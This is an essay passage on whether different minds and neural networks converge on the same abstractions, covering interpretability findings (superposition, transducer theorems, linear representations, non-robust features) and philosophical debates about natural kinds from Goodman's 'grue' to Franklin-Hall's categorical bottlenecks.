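Some neurons look like much clearer cases. Olah and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (2020), described a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Taken as an abstraction, "cat's face or car front" is as odd as a piece of Jupiter joined to a piece of hat. But a network may have to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose it has two neurons for three features that rarely occur together:

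| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron responds to all three features, but the activations of the two neurons together always identify which one is present. The rest of the network can use both activations, so it never needs to group cats with cars. If this explanation is right, the odd grouping is an artifact of looking at one neuron at a time, and the network is not using an unnatural abstraction.

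### Similar predictions without similar insides

Comparing networks directly does not settle whether good predictors must resemble one another. Cifuentes studies this question mathematically, using machines called transducers as simplified world models. A transducer has hidden states. It takes in an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Its *interface* is the full set of probabilities it gives to output sequences for every action sequence.

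In one example, a machine's output alternates between 0 and 1 while the user chooses "continue" and pauses when the user chooses "stay". The machine needs only two states. A four-state machine with two copies of each state can produce the same outputs, and merging the copies turns it into the two-state machine. Cifuentes calls such a merger a reduction. It is a closed coarse-graining that also accounts for actions.

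Convergence would follow if all machines with nearly the same interface could be reduced to one shared machine with only a small error. Cifuentes proves that this is not always possible for unrestricted transducers. There is a simple interface whose machines have no shared reduction at any error tolerance below 1, and at a tolerance of 1 every merger would count as a success.

The cat's house gives a small example of the difficulty. The cat's current floor and its floor a minute later differ 10% of the time. One model can generate the current floor first and then whether the cat moves. Another can generate the later floor in advance and then the current floor from it. Both models have one hidden bit and make the same predictions, but we can't recover either bit exactly from the other.

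Two restrictions restore convergence. The first is to consider only linear transducers, whose states we can add and scale. The smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. Cifuentes proves that it is also stable. If two interfaces differ by at most a sufficiently small ε, and the simplest linear description of the first has finitely many dimensions, then the smallest transducer for the second reduces to the smallest transducer for the first with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends on the first interface. One invertible change of coordinates replaces ω and T with their sum and difference, so even this result doesn't guarantee that a transducer represents ω and T separately.

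The second restriction is to predictive transducers, whose states contain nothing relevant that an observer couldn't infer from past actions and outputs. The smallest machine is again unique, but it can be very sensitive to small disagreements. Cifuentes describes two interfaces that differ by less than one part in a million, but any reduction between their smallest machines has an error of at least one half. The two machines agree almost all the time, but they make completely different predictions after a very rare sequence of events.

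Stability returns if the interfaces must be close after every possible history, including the rare ones. For example, suppose a process emits one of three symbols at each step, repeating the last symbol half the time and switching to each of the others a quarter of the time. Two models of it differ only in the probabilities of the first symbol, so their predictions are identical after that symbol. Cifuentes's theorem guarantees that their smallest machines match closely if those starting probabilities differ by less than 1/12.

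These are theorems about transducers, with no experiments on networks. They are relevant to trained networks only if those networks contain something like linear or predictive transducers. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structure inside transformers, but knows of none that looked for linear structure. The sensitivity to rare histories suggests that similar networks might differ on events that almost never occur. Training gives these events little weight, so two networks with practically the same score could represent them in incompatible ways. Their abstractions would then work equally well in training, but at least one would fail outside it.

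### When a network separates shape from colour

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a problem closer to that of the gear's speed and temperature. The inputs to their networks are objects that are square or circular and red or blue. Subtracting a network's average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second direction. α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If α is 1, the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour.

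The only thing that lowers α is information about a third property, which is true of red squares and blue circles and false of blue squares and red circles. This is the same kind of combination as "match", the concept that replaced the gear's temperature. Let νₓ be the strength of this combined property relative to shape in the network's inputs, and νᵧ its relative strength in the answers the network has to give. In a simple linear network, α ends up at

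(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

Suppose the combined property is a quarter as strong as shape in the inputs. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0 and α reaches 1. If the answers depend on the combined property as much as on shape, νᵧ is 1 and α reaches only 1/3. A network can therefore learn a clean or a muddled concept of shape from the same objects, depending on the task. This supports Harwood's view that goals influence which abstractions a system forms.

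However, the formula also gives the inputs equal weight. If the combined property is absent from the inputs, α reaches 1 whatever the task. Yang and colleagues found that networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, depend even more on the inputs and less on the answers. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. When they trained a deep network on images of three-dimensional shapes, α rose and fell before levelling off well below 1.

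A low α also makes it harder for researchers to read a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier used to read a concept from the network's internal numbers. Suppose a probe trained only on red objects to tell squares from circles would misclassify 2.3% of blue ones if α were 1. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, with everything else equal, its error would rise to 11.5% if α were 0.6 and to 50% if α were 0. The probe can fail this way even if the network separates blue squares from blue circles perfectly well in another direction.

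Yang and colleagues found that removing the nonlinear step improved α and probe performance in two recent models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. They also found that α increases along the visual pathway of macaques.

### Patterns that people don't see

Image networks provide the best example of abstractions that seem unnatural to people but predict well. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can often make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explained this by distinguishing robust features from non-robust ones. Both help predict a picture's label, but only robust features remain useful after small deliberate changes.

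Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that only the fragile features were useful for learning the labels. A network trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary test pictures. Networks with other designs could also learn from the altered pictures.

Features can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a picture has 10,000 independent measurements, each of which averages 0.03 standard deviations above zero for dogs and 0.03 below zero for cats. Any single measurement identifies the animal only 51% of the time, but their sum is right 99.9% of the time. If someone shifts every measurement by 0.06 standard deviations towards the wrong animal, the sum is right only 0.1% of the time, though a person might see no difference in the picture.

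Such features pass part of the test for natural abstractions, because they carry real information about the labels and networks of different designs can use them. But they contradict human-compatibility, the claim that natural abstractions are the ones people use. They also stop working when someone alters the pictures, so they fail outside the conditions in which the network learned them.

Texture is a milder case. Geirhos and colleagues found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) that standard image networks rely more on surface texture than on shape. In an experiment by Landau and colleagues, which Xu and Tenenbaum describe, two-year-olds extended a new name to objects with the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. Texture is a real property too, so both the networks and the children use natural abstractions. One likely reason for the difference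 is that the networks learned from still pictures, while children handle objects and watch them move. Another is that these networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, which makes repeating patterns easy to detect.

### Human-made data

Networks might converge because they learn from things people made. Photographs show scenes that somebody thought worth photographing, and cameras mostly record the wavelengths people can see. Text describes the same scenes in categories people already have. If an image network and a language network both form the concept "car", they may have learned how people picture and describe cars rather than how any mind would divide up the world.

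One neuron in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and text, responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider". People invented the connection between Spider-Man and spiders, so a network could hardly have learned it from data that people had no part in making.

Defenders of convergence reply that no single dataset is enough, but that representations should converge as the data come to include satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else. The objection still applies to the combined data, since people built the instruments and decided where to point them. If no instrument records some property, two networks can agree perfectly and both fail to represent it, which is Harwood's point about the black-and-white camera on a larger scale.

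But shared data can't fully explain convergence. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had the same data in the same order and still learned different representations. Convergence also doesn't always need human examples. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, yet *Natural Abstractions* mentions that it acquired concepts human players use. The networks in Chaabouni and colleagues' colour game invented their words without seeing any human ones. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the cellular automaton rule 54, which generates data from a fixed rule, and the networks apparently learned to track gliders. All three cases still involve some human choices. For example, people invented the rules of chess, and researchers who search a network for human concepts won't notice the other concepts it uses.

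The shared-data explanation is also incomplete, because people have many photographs of dogs only because dogs exist and resemble one another in many ways. A network that learns "dog" from those photographs learns about both human interests and dogs, so agreement between two such networks doesn't separate the two influences. A system that collected its own data with unfamiliar instruments should still end up with many of our concepts if convergence comes from the world, but it might share far fewer if convergence comes from human selection.

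Animals are useful evidence because they never learned from human pictures or text. *Natural Abstractions* quotes a review by Jan Kirchner, who notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines or edges at particular angles. In some mammals these neurons form pinwheel patterns across the surface of the brain, but in others they don't, so the animals share a feature without sharing the same arrangement of neurons. But edges are useful to almost anything with eyes, so this is much better evidence for convergence on simple visual features than on concepts like "dog" or "car".

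## Whether the fault lies in the world or in our purposes

Neurons that respond to edges may be common because edges are part of how the world is organised, or because animals with eyes have similar needs. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about strange categories such as "grue". Some think it misses a division that exists in nature whether or not anyone cares about it. Others think it merely fails to suit creatures like us.

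### Habit and natural selection

Goodman's answer to the puzzle of grue was habit. People *project* a word when they use it to reason from things they have examined to things they haven't, and a word becomes *entrenched* when people have often projected it. People have often projected "green" and never "grue", so by Goodman's rule we should expect emeralds to be green. Entrenchment belongs to the category rather than the sound of the word, so a French speaker who projects "vert" also further entrenches "green". New words can get some entrenchment from related words, so scientists can introduce terms without waiting for a habit to form.

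The rule gives the right answer about emeralds only because of how people happen to have spoken. A community that had always projected "grue" could follow the same rule and expect any emerald first examined after 2030 to be blue, and at least one of the two communities would be wrong. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, objects that making entrenchment the whole reason to prefer "green" would give up the central idea of realism. Realists hold that the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective and doesn't come from human culture or history.

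Quine looked to biology for the source of the habit. He began with a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to support it too. Quine answered that non-black things and non-ravens don't form kinds, any more than grue things do, and that people have an innate flair for recognising kinds.

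The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes an example in which a creature rewarded for responding to a red circle then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some built-in spacing of qualities, all stimuli would be equally alike and no creature could form a habit. An animal that gave equal weight to every property Watanabe counted would be in that position.

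Quine presumed that natural selection produced our sense of similarity, insofar as it fits nature's regularities well enough for simple expectations to succeed. In the same passage, reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that this sense changes as a person matures and that scientific standards eventually replace it. Chemists, for example, group diamond with graphite because both are carbon, though they look nothing alike. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) distinguishes naturalness that depends on the world from cognitive naturalness, which depends on the mind. Quine's account connects the two, because selection tends to remove minds whose sense of similarity fits the world badly.

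But selection can only act on mistakes that animals have already made. Suppose two kinds of bird eat green berries and avoid poisonous blue ones, and one kind has an inborn switch that will reverse its taste in 2030. Until then both kinds eat the same berries and do equally well. A kind whose switch came in 1930 would have died out, but its extinction would not remove birds with later dates. Selection could still favour birds without the switch, because they save the resources needed to run its clock. That advantage would not be evidence about which berries will be poisonous in 2031.

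### Properties that are natural in themselves

David Lewis offered the best-known realist answer in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that every set of things corresponds to some property, but that only a few properties are natural. As Sider quotes him, these properties "ground the objective resemblances and the causal powers of things". On his view, there are just enough of them to describe the world completely without repetition, and he expected physics to find them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the term this way believe that the more natural of two properties would still be more natural if our interests were very different or if intelligent life had never existed.

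Lewis needed natural properties to say what a law of nature is. He took the laws to be the general truths in the theory that best balances simplicity and strength, but how simple a theory is depends on the choice of words. For any true theory, however long, we can define F as a word that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it isn't. "Everything is F" then states the whole theory in three words. Lewis concluded that we can compare theories for simplicity only when they are stated in terms of natural properties, so a theory would not count as simpler just because a grue speaker had short words for it.

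Lewis also used natural properties to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam about meaning. If words could refer to anything that made our sentences true, practically any consistent theory would be true. "All cows are mammals", for example, remains true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to some set that includes them. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation must also assign words to properties that are as natural as possible. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that naturalness affects meaning only through his theory of rationality. On this reading, what a speaker means depends on what it would be reasonable for the speaker to think.

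In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extends this view from properties to all the vocabulary we use to describe reality. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary and sort the fluid by a slanted plane instead. They say nothing false, but Sider thinks they are missing something because they describe their world in the wrong terms.

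Part of what the inhabitants miss can be measured in bits. Suppose the fluid fills a cube, with the real boundary running straight down the middle and the slanted one running from one edge to the opposite edge. A quarter of the fluid on each side of the slanted boundary is then the wrong colour. Knowing only which side of that boundary a drop is on gives 0.19 bits of information about its colour, compared with 1 bit for the real boundary. But the inhabitants could add enough words to their language to recover all the missing information, and no measurement of lost information could support Sider's claim that even then their basic terms would be worse than ours.

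The realist answer also has trouble with everyday categories. Charge and mass may be perfectly natural, but "cat" isn't. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in perfectly natural terms. A definition of "green" in terms of particles would be enormous, and "grue" would add only a date and a few more words, so the two would be almost equally unnatural. By this measure, many odd combinations of charges and masses would be far more natural than "cat". Wentworth's theory handles the temperature of a gas better, because he judges temperature by how many parts of the gas reveal it, however long its definition is.

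### Hirsch's strange languages

Strange categories would be easy to reject if they always left something out, so Eli Hirsch (1993), in *Dividing reality*, considers whole languages that leave nothing out. His *division problem* is to explain why it seems reasonable for our words to divide up the world in ordinary ways when we can imagine so many others.

One of his languages has no word for green things and none for circular things. As *Practically Strange* (1996), a review of the book, explains, it has three other words instead:

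- *gricular* applies to anything that is green or circular;
- *grincular* applies to anything that is green or not circular;
- *ngricular* applies to anything that is circular or not green.

Its speakers can say everything we can. A thing is green exactly when it is both gricular and grincular, and circular exactly when it is both gricular and ngricular. The table gives the shortest full description of four coloured shapes in each language.

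| Shape | English | Griculese |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle | green, circular | gricular, grincular, ngricular |
| Green square | green, not circular | not ngricular |
| Red circle | not green, circular | not grincular |
| Red square | not green, not circular | not gricular |

This language raises a problem that would remain even if we solved Goodman's. A grue speaker expects the wrong colour from 2030 onwards, but Griculese speakers expect the next emerald to be gricular and grincular, that is, green, and they agree with us on every other prediction. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give no reason to reject Griculese, because its three words carry the same information as "green" and "circular" together. Griculese relates to English much as the gear's u and v relate to its speed and temperature.

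Other strange languages differ from ours in what they count as one thing. Such a language might count a table before noon and the same table after noon as two objects, and count the bits of Jupiter, Mars and hat that Filan mentioned on AXRP as one object. Hirsch distinguishes this individuative strangeness from classificatory strangeness, which concerns which things a general word groups together. In both cases, a translation can preserve all the facts.

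Hirsch criticises three explanations of what is wrong with such languages. One is that language has to reflect an objective distinction between natural kinds and other groupings. Even if greenness is natural and being gricular is not, Griculese speakers can know this and say it, using "gricular and grincular" for the natural property. We would still need an argument that every natural property deserves a short word of its own. Nobody thinks English is irrational for having the word "sibling", even though it means "brother or sister".

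Another explanation is that ordinary words are more practical. Griculese would be hard for us to learn, but its speakers might find English just as hard. Griculese descriptions can also be shorter. If the four shapes in the table are equally common, describing one fully takes two terms in English and an average of 1.5 in Griculese. English is more convenient when people ask about colour or shape alone. Calling a leaf green takes two terms in Griculese, and under the same assumption, learning whether something is gricular gives only 0.31 bits about whether it is green.

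The practical explanation is stronger if people have a reason to ask about colour and shape separately. They have a causal reason, as they did for the gear's speed and temperature. Whether a disc rolls depends on its shape, and whether it looks bright through a green filter depends on its colour. Hardly anything happens to all gricular things and to nothing else. An engineer could build a machine that accepts objects if they are green or circular, and people who worked with it all day might well want the word "gricular", but such machines are rare. So the convenience of ordinary words comes partly from how the world works. But Hirsch was asking about reasonableness, and someone who puts up with the inconvenience isn't necessarily irrational.

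The remaining explanation is that strange categories are necessarily built out of ordinary ones. As a claim about words, this faces the same symmetry as "grue" and "bleen", since we can define "green" from "gricular" and "grincular" as easily as the other way round. It is more plausible as a claim about things. A leaf seems to be gricular because it is green, rather than green because it is gricular and grincular. But Griculese speakers might accept this too, and say that their language names the results of more basic facts, as ordinary languages often do.

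### Why naturalness should matter

Even if realists are right that some properties are more natural than others, they still have to explain why we should prefer to think in terms of those properties. Shamik Dasgupta calls this the "problem of missing value" in *Realism and the Absence of Value*.

*Realism and the Value of Explanation* (Andrews 2023) presents the challenge with an invented rival to naturalness. Call a property *gratural* if it has the kind of twist that turns "green" into "grue". A realist may say that natural properties matter because they match the world's natural structure, but by the same reasoning gratural properties matter because they match its gratural structure. Adding that naturalness is itself a natural property doesn't help, because the argument is about whether being natural matters. Dasgupta also considered whether connections to laws, causation or induction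 could make naturalness matter, and found none of them good enough. He suggests going back to a view like Goodman's, in which the world is "a structureless mess onto which we project our own categorizations".

Sider replies with an account of what makes a claim objective. Purists deny that an "appletini", a sweet green drink in a V-shaped glass, is a martini, but many bars call it one. The question isn't objective, because "martini" could have had either meaning and served much the same purpose, and neither meaning fits the structure of the world better. By contrast, suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. We could invent a meaning for "lithium" that excludes that atom and makes "there is lithium on Mars" false. With its usual meaning, the sentence is still objectively true, because the invented meaning is much less natural.

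Sider applies this to the claim that scientists ought to look for laws in natural terms. We could give "ought" a twisted meaning under which scientists "ought" to look for laws in grue-like terms, but this meaning is less natural than ours, so its availability doesn't make the original claim any less objective. This reply relies on naturalness just where Dasgupta questions its importance. Sider accepts this because he aims only to show that a realist can consistently resist the challenge, not to persuade anyone who doubts realism. His reply therefore gives someone undecided between "green" and "grue" no reason to choose one over the other.

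Andrews thinks realists should deny that the value of natural properties needs an explanation. He adds that their opponents face the same demand. If the best properties are the ones we prefer, we can ask why our preferences should guide our theories. This is a fair question, but realists about the value of naturalness have more to explain, because they claim that creatures with other preferences would be wrong, and someone who explains a choice by a preference needn't claim that.

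*The Value of Naturalness* explores more direct answers. One is that explanations in natural terms are better because of what explanation is. A defender of grue can reply that there is also "shmexplanation", which is better in grue-like terms. We would then need a reason to care about explanation rather than shmexplanation.

Prediction gives a partial answer that doesn't require anyone to care about naturalness for its own sake. If an emerald found in 2031 is green, the grue speakers who expected it to be grue will have to call it bleen. They will see that their prediction failed without needing the word "green". This explains why some strange categories are worse once the evidence is in, although before 2030 predictive success doesn't favor either side. It also explains nothing about Griculese, whose speakers are surprised only when we are. Dasgupta's challenge is most serious there, because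 if naturalness matters in that case, it must matter apart from any success in prediction.

### Causes and cross-cutting kinds

Richard Boyd sought a causal basis for natural kinds. He suggested that many natural kinds are groups whose members have properties that stabilise or sustain one another, and he called these groups *homeostatic property clusters* (described in Franklin-Hall, 2014, *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*). A duck's feathers, bill and webbed feet occur together because ducks inherit all three from their parents, and because each helps a duck survive to reproduce.

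Yudkowsky's clusters are patterns in a set of data, and Boyd adds a reason to expect those patterns to continue. Suppose all the red toys in a box are wooden because a child packed it that way. You can infer that a red toy from the box is wooden, but not that a red toy in the shop is. Ducks share features through inheritance, so we can expect ducks that nobody has seen to resemble the ones we know, and ducks in general to share features that nobody has measured. Boyd's account also allows for exceptions, such as a duck born without webbed feet, because no single property has to be present in every member of a kind.

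Explaining natural kinds by their causes doesn't completely remove our purposes from the account. Boyd also described natural kinds as categories that fit our practices of classifying and explaining to the causal structure of the world. Franklin-Hall points out that, under this description, different practices would have meant different kinds. We also still have to choose which causes are relevant, because members of a species share the causes that shape their bones but may not share the ones that wear down their teeth.

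John Dupré, a pluralist, holds that many ways of classifying the same things are equally valid. An evolutionary biologist puts ladybirds and aphids in one group, because both are insects, and lions in another. An ecologist may instead group ladybirds with lions, because both are predators, and aphids with antelopes. "Insect" is a good guide to how an animal is built, and "predator" to what happens to its neighbours when its numbers rise. Neither classification can replace the other, so it would be pointless to ask which one is correct.

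Even the chemical elements may depend on such choices. Franklin-Hall reports a suggestion by the philosopher Robin Hendry that early chemists might have defined elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number if they had cared more about how fast reactions go. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, reacts noticeably more slowly than ordinary hydrogen in many reactions. Those chemists would have divided some substances more finely than we do, but they would have found a real difference, like the observer who can tell two isotopes of argon apart.

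Pluralism doesn't make every category acceptable. "Insect" and "predator" each let us predict many things, while "animals born on a Tuesday" lets us predict practically nothing. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and equates how natural a kind is with how well it supports conclusions about unexamined cases (its projectibility). Dupré's view is also compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows different minds to use different parts of a common stock of abstractions. A stock so large that two minds rarely drew the same abstractions from it would count against the hypothesis.

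### Categories that serve many inquirers

Franklin-Hall agrees with the pluralists that scientists' interests influence their categories and argues that this is a serious problem for realists. If natural kinds don't depend on us, but our categories depend partly on what we want to explain, the two would match only by remarkable luck.

Franklin-Hall doubts that success in science gradually corrects our interests, as realists might argue. She imagines one scientist who wants to know every detail of every individual, and another who cares only about the coarsest patterns. Both would use categories that seem peculiar to us. But they could succeed by their own standards, so neither would learn from their work that they had the wrong interests.

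If natural kinds were whatever categories suited us, and all we wanted was to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four things would form a natural kind. Counting only scientific aims excludes that group, and many natural kinds would then stay the same if scientists' interests shifted. But some would still have been different if scientists had studied only features that cut across the usual groups, such as the wear on animals' teeth. Franklin-Hall therefore defines natural kinds as *categorical bottlenecks*, categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring agents" well. Neighbouring agents have scientific aims and mental abilities somewhat different from ours. A category doesn't have to be the best one for any of them.

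She gives two reasons why our universe contains such bottlenecks. First, features come in clusters, so people who care about different features of animals often group the animals in the same way. Second, some kinds play a part in many different systems. Neurons help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so people who study quite different behaviours will need the concept.

The earlier example of things with 100 yes-or-no features shows how a cluster creates a bottleneck. Suppose 100 inquirers each want to know a different feature of some new thing, but all must rely on a single yes-or-no label for it.

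| Shared label | Bits for the inquirer concerned with the first feature | Bits for each of the other 99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing's type | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.1 |
| Its first feature | 1 | 0.32 | 32.7 |
| Whether its first two features differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The type serves all the inquirers reasonably well. The first feature is the best label for one of them and a worse one for the rest. The label that compares two features helps nobody, not even the two inquirers who want to know those features. If we were the inquirer concerned with the first feature, the type would be less useful to us than that feature, but it would still be the natural kind by Franklin-Hall's standard.

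Her standard also excludes categories that are merely familiar. We could have divided the night sky into different constellations that worked equally well for navigation. Neighbours who grew up with another set would do best with that one, so no set is a bottleneck. Franklin-Hall sees practical value in categories that stay stable across neighbours, because many of our neighbours will be future scientists, who are likely to have different interests from ours.

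Franklin-Hall's account and the natural abstraction hypothesis both connect naturalness with agreement between different minds, and both explain the agreement by the way the world is organised. But for Franklin-Hall, a kind is natural because it serves many inquirers, so a universe without bottlenecks would have no natural kinds. Wentworth instead predicts that minds will agree because of information that exists in the world whether or not anyone uses it, and this prediction could turn out to be false.

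Franklin-Hall and Wentworth also differ over which minds count. For Franklin-Hall, neighbouring agents must be within some distance of us, and she says openly that we set that distance. A category that serves humans and human-like inquirers could therefore be a natural kind for her even if some very different mind had no use for it. Wentworth expects agreement among all minds that are capable enough across many tasks. If he is right, the scientist who loves detail and the one who ignores it would both need many of our categories to pursue their ends, for example to build instruments. That would weaken Franklin-Hall's argument against realists, because some process would lead inquirers with different interests to the same kinds.

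Neither theory explains which features we should start from. Franklin-Hall notes that the clusters are clearest if we leave out highly artificial combinations of features, but that this restriction is notoriously hard to justify. She assumes for the sake of argument that some features are objectively privileged. She also doubts that her argument against realism about kinds would work against realism about features, because it relies on causal facts, which may depend on which features things have. So even a leading view that makes kinds depend on us may need something in the world to be independent of us.

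### Useless to every inquirer

A category's usefulness depends on both the world and our purposes, so strange categories need not fail because of only one of them. Granite is useless as food to every animal we know, partly because of what animals need. Yet everyone would explain this by what granite is made of, rather than by saying that animals have the wrong preferences.

We can find out whether the fault in a particular case lies in the world or in our purposes by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If we keep the board in Harwood's pixel game and swap the players' goals, the player who had no use for "top half" now needs it, so the failure came from that player's purpose. Knowing that a wild deer was born on a Sunday helps us learn almost nothing else about it, whatever we want to know. Knowing the same about a person helps a little, because hospitals schedule many caesareans for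 weekdays, so a baby born on a Sunday is less likely to have arrived by a planned operation. Even if we are equally curious about deer and people, the category works better for people because something in their world makes births depend on the day of the week.

Even a strange category can be useful to some possible inquirer. Somebody might want to sort things in a strange way for its own sake, like the person with the ceiling fans and the geranium. In the example with 100 features, a newcomer who wanted to know only whether the first two features differ would get a full answer from the label that helped nobody else. Almost any category we can apply would satisfy someone who wanted only to apply it. For most strange categories, then, the claim that they are useless has to be limited to inquirers who want to learn something further.

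Whether the number of gas molecules is odd or even fails as an abstraction even without that restriction, because a collector who cared about nothing else still couldn't keep track of it. The way molecules move makes it impossible to track for any observer with limited precision, and that is why it is impractical. Calling it impractical is therefore compatible with calling it impossible.

Griculese shows that a category can be strange without failing in this way. Its speakers lose no information and make the same predictions as we do. At worst, their words are awkward for anyone who asks about colour or shape alone, and a speaker who usually describes both may not find them awkward.
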